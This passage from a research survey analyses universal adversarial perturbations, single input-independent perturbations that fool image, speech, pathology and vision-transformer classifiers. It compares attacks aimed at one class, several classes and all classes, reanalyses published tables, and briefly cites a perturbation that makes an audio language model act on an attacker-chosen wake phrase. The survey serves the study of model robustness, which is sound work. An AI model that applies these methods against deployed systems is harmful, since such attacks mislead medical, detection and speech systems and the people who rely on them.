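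The approach assumes that the layer responds almost linearly to such small perturbations, and that a large disturbance there grows through the later layers until the label is wrong. At an L∞ budget of 10, perturbations computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of ImageNet's validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. On VGG-19, using only 16 images gave a rate of 56%, and with more images the rate levelled off at about 63%. Since a direction computed from 16 images works on most of the other 50,000, it must reflect something that the images share.

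The second assumption is weaker, because layers with larger singular values do not always yield better attacks, as they should if disturbing a layer were all that mattered. On VGG-19, the perturbation from an early pooling layer with a singular value of 785 fooled 60% of images, while the one from the next layer reported, with a singular value of 1,275, fooled only 33%.

Another method starts from gradients of the loss. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, apply it to neural networks that recover a transmitted message from a noisy signal. They credit the method to work by Choi and Farnia from 2022. It has three steps:

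1. For each of N received signals, compute the gradient qᵢ of the loss, smoothed by averaging over small random noise.
2. Average the matrices qᵢqᵢᵀ to obtain the second-moment matrix Σ.
3. Take the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue and scale it to the budget.

Smoothing guarantees that the gradient changes no faster than some rate β. A step of size α along a unit direction w then raises the loss on signal i by at least α(w · qᵢ) − βα²/2. This guaranteed gain is largest at α = (w · qᵢ)/β, where it equals (w · qᵢ)²/2β. Its average over the signals is wᵀΣw/2β, which is largest when w is the top eigenvector of Σ. If the top eigenvalue is clearly larger than the next, the error in the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

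This derivation lets each signal have its own step size and sign, so it finds the best shared line, which need not be the best shared perturbation. If two inputs have exactly opposite gradients, the gradients sum to zero, but the eigenvector still points along their common line, and a step along that line harms one input and helps the other. This problem does not arise in the linear illustration with ρ above 0, where the top eigenvector points along the sum of the K directions and its eigenvalue is the square of the fraction in the table.

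Lei and colleagues then applied to all signals one fixed vector whose norm was a thousandth of the signal's. For one decoder and code at the highest signal quality tested, one message in 50,000 contained an error without an attack. The rate rose to one in 9,800 with random noise, one in 340 with the universal perturbation and one in 26 when each signal had its own perturbation. The universal perturbation thus caused about a thirteenth as many errors as the individual perturbations, but still almost 30 times as many as noise of the same size.

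### Dominant classes and the ceiling they set

Perturbed images from different groups of classes tend to receive different dominant labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single label. In a more extreme case, Mummadi and colleagues found that an undefended network with 200 ImageNet classes gave nearly all the perturbed images the same label.

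A linear classifier behaves like this too. Its score for class c is w_c · x, so adding v changes that score by w_c · v for every input. If v is large enough, the class with the largest w_c · v has the highest score on every input.

A dominant class limits success. If a perturbation gives every input the same label, it does not fool the inputs that already had that label. With k equally common classes, the fooling rate therefore cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two classes, 91.7% for 12 and 99.9% for 1,000. The two-class linear classifier above exactly reaches its limit.

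The ceiling's effect depends on how many classes the attack must cover. An attacker who wants to fool 11 of 12 classes can push everything into the twelfth and, in principle, fool every input from those 11. The dominant class is necessarily under attack only when the attack must cover all 12. If this were the only mechanism, success would stay level up to 11 classes and drop by 8.3 points at the twelfth. The loss can come earlier if the easiest dominant class to reach is one of those under attack, and an attack on that class alone would then fool no inputs. The ceiling disappears if the perturbation pushes inputs of the dominant class into other classes.

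Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found the effect in a 12-class speech-command model. "Left" or "unknown" dominated under nine of ten perturbations, and fooling rates within the dominant classes were mostly close to zero. The average fooling rate was 37.9% over all classes and 41.7% without the dominant ones, so most of the shortfall came from inputs in the other classes, whose labels were free to change, rather than from the ceiling.

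In the same study, Vadillo and colleagues tested the 2016 suggestion that dominant classes occupy large regions of input space. They generated a million random sounds, and the model labelled every one "silence", which was never a dominant class. This counts against the suggestion, although random sounds provide little evidence about the space close to real recordings, where the perturbations act.

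Their own explanation is that the model is more sensitive to the features of some classes than of others. The model assigned the perturbation alone to the dominant class with high confidence. This confidence rose with the fooling rate as the algorithm built a perturbation, with an average correlation of 0.79 in the first pass. They also tried the reverse, searching without any recordings for faint sounds that the model confidently assigned to a chosen class. Adding these sounds to recordings fooled the model on 17% to 33% of them on average, depending on the class, and the model gave most of those misclassified recordings the chosen label. The rates were highest for "left" and "unknown".

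Barring the dominant classes lowered the fooling rate. When Vadillo and colleagues stopped the algorithm from pushing inputs towards "left", "unknown" became dominant and the average fooling rate fell from 37.9% to 34.9%. When they barred both, "up", "right" and "go" became dominant and the rate fell to 33.8%. They still suggest that an attack without dominant classes could be stronger, but their experiment did not test this because new dominant classes replaced the barred ones.

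### Adding structure and erasing it

Mummadi and colleagues propose another reason why a perturbation is less effective when images share it. An image-specific perturbation can add structure that suggests a wrong answer and can also weaken structure that supports the right one. To weaken an edge, the attacker has to know where it is. A universal perturbation has to work on unseen images, so it can only add misleading structure, and it compensates by using stronger patterns. Knowing the images in advance would not help much if there were many of them, because a perturbation of limited size cannot cancel the details of every image.

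In the linear illustration, erasing corresponds to the part of each uᵢ that is specific to one input, and adding corresponds to the common part. Erasing therefore contributes less as K grows, and adding produces the plateau. The correspondence is loose, since images can share structure that a single perturbation might weaken. Images of one class probably share more of this structure than images of many classes, which would give single-class attacks a further advantage.

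The direct evidence is thin and comes mainly from one street scene, on which Mummadi and colleagues compared two perturbations for a network that labels every pixel. The image-specific perturbation weakened the edges of windowsills and added vegetation, whereas the universal one only added patterns from the target scene. They also point to a consistent result from training, in which a network trained on shared perturbations resisted universal attacks better than one trained on image-specific perturbations, but resisted image-specific attacks less well. A more direct test would split each perturbation into a component that reduces evidence for the correct class and one that raises evidence for another, and measure both as K increases.

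### Where the accounts conflict

The flat account predicts that v and −v mostly fool different inputs, while the curved account, in which boundaries bend around the inputs, predicts that they fool largely the same ones. Jetley and colleagues found that class scores were roughly symmetrical between the two signs. This favours the curved account, but they had chosen the directions they measured for their curvature, so the test needs perturbations from an ordinary universal attack.

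It is also unclear whether curvature identifies anything that boundary directions miss. On LeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained much better attacks from the curved subspace. But Jetley and colleagues found that the singular vectors of image-specific perturbations gave the same results as curved directions, and stopped computing curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group counted how many images random vectors fooled, while Jetley's measured how accurately networks classified images projected onto each subspace. Comparing fooling rates for the curved and boundary-direction subspaces, with equal dimensions and budgets and on several networks, would show whether the findings conflict.

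Speech is a problem for the subspace account. Vadillo and colleagues found that in raw sound waves, the singular values of input-specific perturbations declined about as slowly as those of random noise, even though universal perturbations of the raw waves exist. They found a small set of strong axes only after converting the sounds into the frequency-based features that the network receives. Random vectors from the first 100 of these axes fooled about 48% of recordings, compared with 17% for axes computed from random noise. A universal attack can therefore exist without a low-dimensional subspace of the raw input. Vadillo and colleagues did not measure curvature, so a curved subspace in the raw waves remains possible.

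The sharpest disagreement is over how perturbations affect the network. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that theirs disrupt edge detection in early layers, while Jetley and colleagues and Vadillo and colleagues describe perturbations that supply evidence for a particular class. Disruption should scatter the predicted labels and lower the network's confidence, whereas evidence for one class should concentrate the labels and keep confidence high. In Khrulkov and Oseledets's examples, ResNet-50 went from 94.2% confidence in "mashed potato" to 21.7% in "stole", and VGG-19 gave different wrong labels to different images. Tallying labels and confidences over the whole validation set could settle the question, which a few examples cannot. The answer matters because the ceiling of 1 − 1/k applies only if the labels converge on one class.

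## The speech-command experiment that compared three levels

Vadillo and Santana's study introduced the three levels and is also the most direct test of them. They attacked one 12-class network with perturbations made for a single class, for pairs of classes and for all twelve. In the abstract, they conclude that effective perturbations become less feasible as the level rises, but in the discussion they write that Level 3 is not necessarily harder than Level 2. In their tables, success drops sharply from one class to two but hardly any further from two to twelve.

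### The network and the search

Each one-second recording has 16,000 values, so a perturbation is a list of 16,000 numbers that the attacker adds to the sound wave. The network, which is small by current standards, converts the sound into frequency-based features, passes them through two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and returns a label. Before any attack, it labelled 85.5% of the test recordings correctly.

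Vadillo and Santana started from the 2016 image algorithm, but on speech its fooling rate became highly unstable from one push to the next, so they added a hill-climbing rule. After each push, and any trimming to fit the budget, the algorithm recomputes the fooling rate on the whole training set and keeps the new perturbation only if the rate rises. In the earlier two-pixel example with a budget of 1.2, this rule would keep (1, 0), which fools image A, and reject (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither image. The search can get stuck because it can never pass through a worse perturbation to reach a better one.

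The perturbation's L2 norm was limited to 0.1 at every level. Spread evenly over a recording, that changes each value of the sound wave, which runs from −1 to 1, by about 0.0008. The search stopped at a fooling rate of 90% or after five passes through the training recordings. None of the reported perturbations reached 90%.

For each attack, Vadillo and Santana ran five trials with different training recordings and reported the perturbation that fooled the network on the most training recordings. They tested it on recordings they had not used to find it, counting only those the network had labelled correctly before the attack.

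The training data differed between levels. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020), a listening study with the same perturbations, reports that Level 1 used 1,000 recordings of one class. Level 2 used 500 recordings from each of two classes. Level 3 apparently used 100 from each of the twelve, since all its training rates are whole percentages. The total is therefore similar at each level, but the number per class falls by a factor of ten from Level 1 to Level 3.

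Overfitting does not seem to explain the results. The average gap between training and held-out success was 3.6 points at Level 1, 3.8 at Level 2 and 1.9 at Level 3, so the Level 3 perturbation overfitted least. Success fell even on the training recordings, from 70.0% at Level 1 to 56.5% at Level 2 and 52.6% at Level 3.

### Differences between the classes

The table gives fooling rates on held-out recordings. The column of five-trial means comes from the listening study.

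| Class | Correct before the attack | Level 1, reported perturbation | Level 1, mean of five trials | Level 3, reported perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 74.6% | 83.8% | 79.4% | 66.2% |
| Go | 77.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 63.3% |
| On | 87.1% | 75.7% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Up | 92.0% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 61.9% |
| Yes | 94.0% | 74.4% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Off | 81.6% | 73.5% | 70.9% | 68.6% |
| Unknown | 66.4% | 73.1% | 73.5% | 61.6% |
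| Down | 80.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 44.8% |
| Right | 88.6% | 63.8% | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Stop | 93.7% | 61.8% | 57.3% | 43.4% |
| Left | 89.8% | 49.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Silence | 99.5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Unweighted mean | 85.5% | 66.4% | 61.5% | 50.7% |

At Level 1, the rates range from 19.5% for "silence" to 83.8% for "no", a much larger gap than the one between levels. An average over a few classes therefore depends heavily on which classes it includes.

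"Silence" is by far the hardest class to fool. Vadillo and Santana attribute this to the recordings, which contain only background noise. It also fits the later finding that this network labels random noise as "silence". The two easiest classes, "no" and "go", are among the three that the network recognises least reliably, so many of their recordings may already lie close to a boundary. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the network recognises "yes" 94% of the time and the attack still fools it on three-quarters of those recordings.

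The "unknown" class has a success rate of 73.1%, which is above the average. This is more surprising, because the class contains many different words that are not among the ten commands, which might make a shared perturbation less effective. How similar a class's inputs sound to a human does not seem to determine how easy the class is to attack.

The drop from Level 1 to Level 3 appears in all twelve classes, although it is tiny for "silence" and only five points for "off". This is the most solid result in the study because it doesn't depend on how the classes are averaged, and the Level 3 perturbation had a budget at least as large as that at Level 1.

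### The same pairs at all three levels

For Level 2, Vadillo and Santana chose six pairs that differ in how similar the words sound and how easily the network confuses them. Held-out success ranged from 35.6% for "silence" with "unknown" to 68.4% for "no" with "go", with an unweighted mean of 52.7%. They report an overall rate of 46.6% for Level 3. Success therefore falls steadily from the Level 1 mean of 66.4%, as described in the abstract.

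The table's Level 3 figure of 46.64% is probably a misprint for 49.64%. In their follow-up on the same network, Vadillo and colleagues list how many test recordings each class contains. Using those numbers to convert the percentages back into counts, the Level 3 perturbation fooled 2,076 of 4,182 recordings, or 49.64%. The text of the original study also gives the total as "near 50%".

A larger problem is that the three averages don't all cover the same classes. Levels 1 and 3 cover all twelve, while the six Level 2 pairs leave out "down", "right" and "on" and include "no", "up" and "unknown" twice. The next table compares the levels more fairly, using the counts for the same pairs of classes. At Level 1 each class in the pair gets its own perturbation, at Level 2 the two share one, and at Level 3 the perturbation made for all twelve classes is applied to just those two.

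| Pair | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, go | 81.9% | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| No, up | 79.1% | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| Up, off | 74.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Unknown, stop | 66.5% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
| Yes, left | 62.4% | 36.8% | 34.2% |
| Silence, unknown | 40.9% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Mean | 67.6% | 52.7% | 52.4% |

The success rate falls by 15 points on average when a perturbation must fool two classes instead of one, and it falls for every pair. Going from two classes to twelve lowers it by 0.3 points, and in three of the six pairs the Level 3 perturbation does better than the one made for that pair. It fooled 21 more recordings for "up" with "off" and 23 more for "unknown" with "stop", but only two more out of 677 for "silence" with "unknown", which is effectively a tie.

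The results support the abstract's comparison of Level 1 with Levels 2 and 3, and the discussion's comparison of Levels 2 and 3 with each other. They don't show the steady decline that the abstract's wording suggests.

### How a perturbation for twelve classes can win on two

If the search were perfect, the perturbation for "up" and "off" would fool at least as many of the recordings used to fit it as the Level 3 perturbation would. But these rates come from held-out recordings, so chance could explain why the Level 3 perturbation did better. With separate samples of this size, a difference of about 2.5 points for "up" with "off" and 2.8 points for "unknown" with "stop" would not be unusual, and the observed differences are 2.9 and 3.5. Vadillo and Santana tested both perturbations on the same recordings, however, which probably makes chance a less likely explanation. The Level 3 perturbation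 also had higher rates on its own training recordings, where it fooled 71.5% of "up" and "off", against 67.5% for the pair's perturbation, and 53.5% of "unknown" and "stop", against 48.9%. The training recordings were different, with only about 100 per class at Level 3, so these rates support the held-out result but don't prove it.

Imperfect search looks like the better explanation, because there are signs of it elsewhere in the tables:

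- For "on", the reported Level 1 perturbation fooled 75.7% of held-out recordings, but the mean over all five trials was 53.3%. The other four therefore averaged about 48%, well below the 57.4% that the Level 3 perturbation reached on the same class.
- The perturbation for "yes" with "left" fooled 281 "yes" recordings and no "left" recordings. The one made for "yes" alone fooled 293, so it would have done better on the pair even if it had no effect at all on "left".

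The search's results can vary by nearly 30 points between trials, so they can't show whether Level 2 and Level 3 differ by a few points. The safeguard described earlier, which uses the Level 3 perturbation for any pair on which it does better, raises the Level 2 mean from 52.7% to 53.8%. Strictly, one should make this choice on the training recordings, not the held-out ones. Starting each pair's search from the Level 3 perturbation might raise the mean further.

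The search method can greatly affect how well a perturbation works on new recordings. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) compared a greedy search like the 2016 algorithm with a penalty method, which minimises the loudness of the perturbation plus a penalty for recordings on which it does not yet fool the network. Unlike the greedy search, the penalty method keeps using recordings on which the perturbation already succeeds. Both methods fooled one environmental-sound network on about 90% of the training recordings, but on new recordings the greedy perturbation succeeded on 41.2% and the penalty perturbation on 87.6%. Some of that gain may come from volume, since the penalty perturbation was about 5 decibels louder relative to the recordings.

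### The louder Level 3 perturbation

Loudness also complicates the speech-command comparison. Vadillo and Santana measured it as the perturbation's highest peak relative to the recording's, in decibels. On average, the Level 3 perturbation peaked 36.4 decibels below the recording. The Level 1 and Level 2 perturbations were quieter, at 41.6 and 41.7 decibels below. The Level 3 perturbation's peak was about 7 decibels above that of the perturbation for "up" and "off", or more than twice as high.

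This is possible under an equal L2 bound because the Level 3 perturbation may concentrate the same energy in fewer moments, or the pair's perturbation may have ended up below the bound. The study does not give the final norms, so it's hard to tell which. If the pair's perturbation did end up below the bound, 62.0% underestimates how often an attacker could fool the model on "up" and "off" within that bound, since the listening study found that scaling up a Level 1 perturbation raises its fooling rate.

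Loudness can't explain the drop in success from Level 1 to Level 3, because the Level 3 perturbation had the higher peak but still fooled fewer recordings in every class.

A perturbation with a low peak can still be audible. In the listening study, 18 people heard a clean recording and a perturbed one, then said which of the two a third clip repeated. They were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones, and 55.6% for loud ones, compared with 50% for guessing. All these perturbations were Level 1. The audio samples on the companion web page, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, show why peak level is a misleading measure. One perturbation is 40 decibels below the recording by peak but only 19 decibels below it by average loudness in the stretches without speech.

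### What happened to "left"

The fooling rate changes most for "left", falling from 49.7% at Level 1 to exactly zero at Level 3, probably because "left" was the dominant class. This is an inference, since the original tables do not list the wrong labels, but the follow-up supports it. In five of the ten Level 3 perturbations that Vadillo and colleagues computed in the follow-up, "left" received 87% to 94% of the wrong labels, and its own fooling rate rounded to zero in all five. In the one run that "up" dominated, the fooling rate was zero for "up" and 29% for "left".

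The same thing may have happened with "yes" and "left", where the shared perturbation fooled 71.3% of "yes" recordings and none of "left". Even a perfect attack on "yes" alone would fool just 52% of the two words' recordings. An attacker would do better to push both words towards a third class, but hill climbing may have prevented this. Once most "yes" recordings were classified as "left", a step that fooled some "left" recordings could easily have returned more "yes" recordings to their correct class, and the rule would then have rejected it.

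The class "left" accounts for a good part, but not most, of the decline from Level 1 to Level 3. The Level 1 perturbations together fooled 2,730 recordings and the Level 3 perturbation fooled 2,076, and "left" accounts for 184 of that difference of 654. Without that class, success still falls from 66.8% to 54.5%.

### Six pairs and one small network

Level 2 covers 66 possible pairs of classes and 4,016 sets of three to eleven classes. Vadillo and Santana tested six of the pairs and none of the larger sets. Success might stay flat from two classes to twelve, or it might dip and recover as the search finds better dominant classes. The success rate also depends heavily on the pair. Three of the six have rates above 60% and average 65.4%, while the other three are below 50% and average 39.9%. The sample does represent the two hardest classes, "silence" and "left", in proportion, since each appears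 in one of the six pairs, the same share as among all 66. But six pairs are too few to estimate the mean over all 66 to within a few points, and the theorem about falling success concerns that mean.

Reporting the best of five trials probably makes the decline look gentler than is typical. The five Level 1 trials had an average success rate of about 60% over all recordings. The ten Level 3 perturbations in the follow-up had success rates between 30.1% and 46.3%, with a mean of 37.9%, all below the original's 49.6%. The gap between Level 1 and Level 3 is therefore around 22 points for typical runs, compared with 16 for the reported ones. The follow-up used the same network, budget and algorithm, but only for Level 3, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of all three levels.

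Other speech attacks have exceeded 50% success with a fully universal perturbation. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli and colleagues attacked a different network, the winner of a public speech-recognition challenge, and fooled it on 83.4% of unseen speech commands with the greedy search and 87.5% with the penalty method. However, their perturbations were far louder, with peaks only 18 and 21 decibels below those of the recordings. The paper includes no single-class or pairwise attacks on that network, so it gives a success rate for Level 3 but doesn't show how success changes across the levels.

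Recent work on much larger models leaves the same gap. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal perturbation that makes a model respond as if it had heard a phrase the attacker chose. For the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", the perturbation succeeded on 61.0% of recordings from the Speech Commands dataset, although it had been computed from a different collection of speech. Random noise never succeeded. This targeted attack was on a different kind of system, and its goal was harder than causing any wrong label out of twelve. The result confirms that a single perturbation can work across very different recordings, but the experiment did not vary how many kinds of speech the perturbation had to cover.

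## Image experiments that widen the attack from one class to all classes

In Vadillo and Santana's speech experiment, success fell between one class and two and then barely changed. Image experiments cover a much wider range, up to 1,000 classes, and in most of them success falls as the attack covers more classes. The size of the fall is hard to measure because the perturbation budget or the loss function often changes along with the number of classes, and some attackers try to avoid affecting the remaining classes.

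### Tissue images attacked at three scopes

A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on millions of microscope images of tissue. It turns each new image into a list of numbers, called features, which simpler models use to recognise cancer and other conditions. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, UNI2-h, with a linear classifier that uses its features to sort small patches of bowel tissue into nine classes, such as fat, mucus and tumour. Without an attack, the classifier labels 97.37% of patches correctly.

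The three scopes correspond to what an attacker knows about a patient. An attacker with an exact digital copy of a patch can compute a perturbation for that patch alone. One who knows only the tissue type can use a perturbation made for that class, and one who knows nothing needs a universal perturbation. The table gives the accuracy after each attack. For the class-specific attack, this accuracy is measured only on patches of the attacked class.

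| Perturbation made for | Patches used to compute it | New patches |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| All nine classes | 14.10% | 12.27% |

On the patches used to compute the perturbation, the attack gets weaker as its scope widens, as the inequalities for a perfect search require. On new patches, the order reverses. A perturbation fitted to one patch does almost nothing to others, as expected. More surprisingly, the class-specific perturbation leaves 29.80% of new patches from its own class correctly classified, while the universal one leaves only 12.27% correct across all classes, close to the 11% that guessing would give with nine equally common classes.

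Unless the two averages weight the classes very differently, an attacker who knows the class would do better on new patches with the universal perturbation than with the class-specific one. The best class-specific perturbation can't be worse than the universal one, so the class-specific search must have missed much better perturbations, probably because it overfitted.

The loss may be part of the reason. For one patch or one class, Wang and colleagues pushed the classifier away from the correct label. For the universal attack, they made the features of the perturbed image as different as possible from those of the original. They also hid random parts of the input during the search and ignored some of the gradient, to keep the perturbation from overfitting to UNI2-h. They did not try each loss at all three scopes, so the effect of the loss can't be separated from that of the scope. The universal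 perturbation had an L∞ budget of 20 out of 255, but they don't give the budget for the narrower attacks in the main text.

The extra randomness also makes the universal attack look weaker than it could be. It helped the perturbation work on other models, but when Wang and colleagues removed it, the attack on UNI2-h itself became stronger. The rise from 1.42% to 14.10% on the patches used is therefore partly due to the extra randomness. More data would probably not have helped the universal attack, since 900 patches worked about as well as 100,000.

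Benz and colleagues conclude that class-specific perturbations can't serve as a practical attack, because the attacker doesn't know the true class of an incoming image. Gupta and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to stop a filter from labelling any image "indecent" can get around this by adding the perturbation for that class to every image. In face privacy, the person using the perturbation does know the class. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes "identity-specific" perturbations, in which one mask protects all of a person's photographs from face recognition. Its method needs only one photograph of the person, whereas earlier methods of this kind needed many.

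### Attacks that make a network do more work

*DeSparsify* (2024) compares the same three scopes under a single budget, which makes it a cleaner test, but the attacker has a different goal. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, cuts an image into small squares called tokens. Some versions save computation by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. The attack makes the network keep these tokens and tries to leave the predicted label unchanged.

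The natural measure of success is the share of the saved computation that the attack restores, so at 100% the network saves nothing. The table shows this share for three token-dropping methods on one ImageNet network.

| Method | L∞ budget | One image | One class | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 8/255 | 54% | 12% | 5% |
| ATS | 16/255 | 74% | 21% | 14% |
| ATS | 32/255 | 89% | 32% | 18% |
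| AdaViT | 8/255 | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| AdaViT | 16/255 | 44% | 30% | 19% |
| AdaViT | 32/255 | 45% | 36% | 29% |
| A-ViT | 8/255 | 86% | 29% | 11% |
| A-ViT | 16/255 | 100% | 49% | 25% |
| A-ViT | 32/255 | 100% | 78% | 53% |

In every row, success falls from image-specific to class-specific perturbations, and again from class-specific to universal ones. The first drop is usually larger, but it combines the effect of covering more images with the effect of testing on new ones, because only the image-specific perturbations were tested on the images used to make them. The comparison between class-specific and universal perturbations is fairer because each was made from 1,000 training images.

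Doubling the budget roughly makes up for widening the attack from one class to all classes. In all six comparisons the table allows, a universal perturbation with twice the budget of a class-specific one comes within four points of it. The figures at 32/255 are less reliable because the class-specific attack often failed to preserve the labels at that budget. It left the network's accuracy at 20% to 26%, compared with 48% to 55% for the universal attack. This difference was much smaller at the lower budgets.

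Against ATS, a universal perturbation took 976 seconds to compute, about as long as 65 image-specific ones.

In *QuantAttack*, Baras, Zolfi and colleagues (2023) had earlier made a similar comparison for a different way of saving computation. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, so multiplying them takes less computation. The scheme they attacked uses 8 bits but returns to 16 for any column of numbers that contains an unusually large value, called an outlier. The perturbation creates outliers, so the network does more of its multiplications in 16 bits.

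| Network and measure | One image | One class | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, outliers relative to a clean image | 16.8× | 3.7× | 3.1× |
| DeiT, outliers relative to a clean image | 5.3× | 2.7× | 2.3× |
| ViT, extra graphics memory | 17.2% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| DeiT, extra graphics memory | 29.1% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

The class-specific perturbations did only slightly better than the universal ones, except in memory use on ViT. Both had a budget of 32/255, so the comparison is fair. The image-specific perturbations produced far more outliers with a budget of only 16/255, so the table understates how much an attacker loses by using the same perturbation for more than one image.

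The large budget may partly explain the small gap between one class and all classes. In *DeSparsify*, the class-specific attack restored 1.8 to 2.6 times as much computation as the universal attack at a budget of 8/255, but only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much at 32/255. We can't infer much about fooling rates from either result, since an attack can raise a network's workload without moving an image across a boundary between classes.

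More recent studies often compare only two scopes. For example, *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images with perturbations confined to a band of the picture. With a single shared perturbation, about 35% of fake images passed as real. Perturbations computed separately for each image succeeded more often. The paper does not include a class-specific attack, whose scope would fall between these two.

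### Attacking some classes and sparing the rest

*CD-UAP*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the most detailed image experiment on the number of classes, but its attacker also tries to avoid fooling the model on any class outside the chosen group. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimise a loss with two parts.

For an image from an attacked class, let c be the label that the network originally gave it, and let z be the network's scores for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The loss is:

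L_attacked = max(0, z_c − largest other z)

Suppose the score for "fox" is 9 and the next highest is 6. The loss is then 3, and it falls to zero once another class overtakes "fox". After that, pushing the same image further doesn't reduce the loss. This has much the same purpose as the cap that Mummadi and colleagues put on their loss, which stops a few images from dominating the search. For an image from a spared class, the loss is the cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the image's original label.

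Half the images in each batch come from attacked classes and half from spared ones. When five of 100 classes were attacked, accuracy in those classes fell by 48.8 points with these balanced batches, but by only 8.0 points when images were drawn at random and 95% of them came from spared classes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with an L∞ budget of 10/255. Some groups they chose had consecutively numbered classes, and others had classes numbered at regular intervals. CIFAR-100 numbers its classes alphabetically, so consecutive classes need not look alike. The table gives VGG19's results on test images.

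| Attacked classes | Accuracy before | Fall in attacked classes | Share of accuracy lost | Fall in spared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 consecutive | 68.0% | 54.5 points | 80% | 17.0 points |
| 10 consecutive | 73.7% | 42.7 points | 58% | 22.6 points |
| 20 consecutive | 70.6% | 36.7 points | 52% | 23.3 points |
| 5 spaced out | 63.0% | 44.0 points | 70% | 17.5 points |
| 10 spaced out | 69.1% | 43.7 points | 63% | 21.6 points |
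| 20 spaced out | 68.2% | 38.7 points | 57% | 23.3 points |

(The paper's notation for the largest consecutive group implies 21 classes, but with 100 test images per class the reported accuracies are only possible with 20.)

For consecutive classes, the attack weakens quickly at first and then more slowly. For the spaced groups, the drop in accuracy points is almost the same with five classes as with ten, but the network was already worse at recognising the five spaced classes, so the attack had less accuracy to remove. As a share of the original accuracy, success falls steadily in both series. The two groups of five still differ by about ten percentage points on either measure, so how fast success falls depends heavily on which classes the experimenter chooses. The attack weakens similarly on ResNet56, the other network tested, where it lowers accuracy by 49.0, 39.7 and 34.9 points for the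 consecutive groups.

The spared classes also suffer more as the attacked group grows. The perturbation thus gets worse at both of its jobs.

### Why the middle of the range is hardest

When Zhang and colleagues extended the test to larger groups of classes, the attack worked best on up to 10 classes or more than 90, and less well in between. The recovery above 90 doesn't contradict the theorem on average success, because the theorem doesn't cover attackers who must avoid fooling the model on the other classes.

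The perturbation has to treat each attacked class differently from each spared class, so the number of pairs of one attacked and one spared class roughly indicates the difficulty. With 5 of 100 classes attacked, there are 5 × 95 = 475 pairs. With 50 there are 2,500, and with 95 there are 475 again. With all 100 attacked, there are no pairs and the attack is an ordinary universal one. The count ignores how similar the classes are, so it explains the general shape of the curve but can't predict its values.

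The half-and-half batches may also contribute to the decline on the left side of the curve. Each attacked class supplies a tenth of every batch when there are 5 of them, but only a hundredth when there are 50, so each has less weight in the search as the group grows. This can't be the whole explanation, since the attack recovers above 90 classes, where each attacked class has even less weight.

### One superclass against two

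CIFAR-100 also groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each, such as "fish", which contains aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. Zhang and colleagues attacked each superclass separately, then attacked them in ten pairs. Each superclass appears in exactly one pair, so the average for single superclasses and the average for pairs cover the same images. In the speech experiment, the pairs had uneven coverage.

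On VGG19, accuracy in the attacked classes fell by an average of 49.3 points when the attack targeted one superclass and 41.3 when it targeted two. On ResNet56, the averages were 51.5 and 45.4. In all ten cases on both networks, attacking a pair of superclasses together reduced accuracy less than the mean of attacking them separately. The other classes' average accuracy loss on VGG19 rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5 points, so better protection for those classes doesn't explain the weaker attack.

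Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to greater variation among the attacked classes, and the results for pairs of superclasses give this some support. The two vehicle superclasses lost least from sharing a perturbation, 2.7 points on VGG19 and 2.2 on ResNet56, while flowers and food containers lost most, 13.4 and 9.7. But how similar classes look to people does not reliably predict which ones can share a perturbation. Fish and aquatic mammals lost about 7 points on each network, more than small mammals and trees did on VGG19.

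Related classes also don't seem much easier to attack together than unrelated ones. The average fall for a superclass on VGG19 is 49.3 points, which is between the falls of 54.5 and 44.0 points for the two groups of five in the previous table. However, two groups are too few to be sure.

The choice of classes can matter more than their number. When the attack targeted groups of three related ImageNet classes with a budget of 15/255, VGG16's accuracy fell by 69.3 points for aircraft but only 20.0 for space objects. VGG16 was less accurate on the space objects before the attack (56.7% versus 78.0%), but the attack also removed a much smaller share of that accuracy.

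A targeted version of the attack shows a smaller decline. Benz et al. (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, pushed images of one chosen class towards one chosen wrong label, again while trying to leave predictions for the other classes unchanged. On ImageNet, this worked on about 75% of test images from the attacked class. When three classes had to move to the same wrong label, average success was 67% to 70% on VGG16, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. The share of images from other classes that received the chosen label rose from about 16% to between 26% and 29%. The single-class and three-class tests mostly used different classes and targets, so the five-to-eight-point drop in success is only a rough estimate.

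### What happens when the attacker stops sparing

Much of the decline on CIFAR-100 disappears without the second goal of protecting the non-targeted classes. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation for ResNet56 from images of only five classes and did nothing to protect the other 95.

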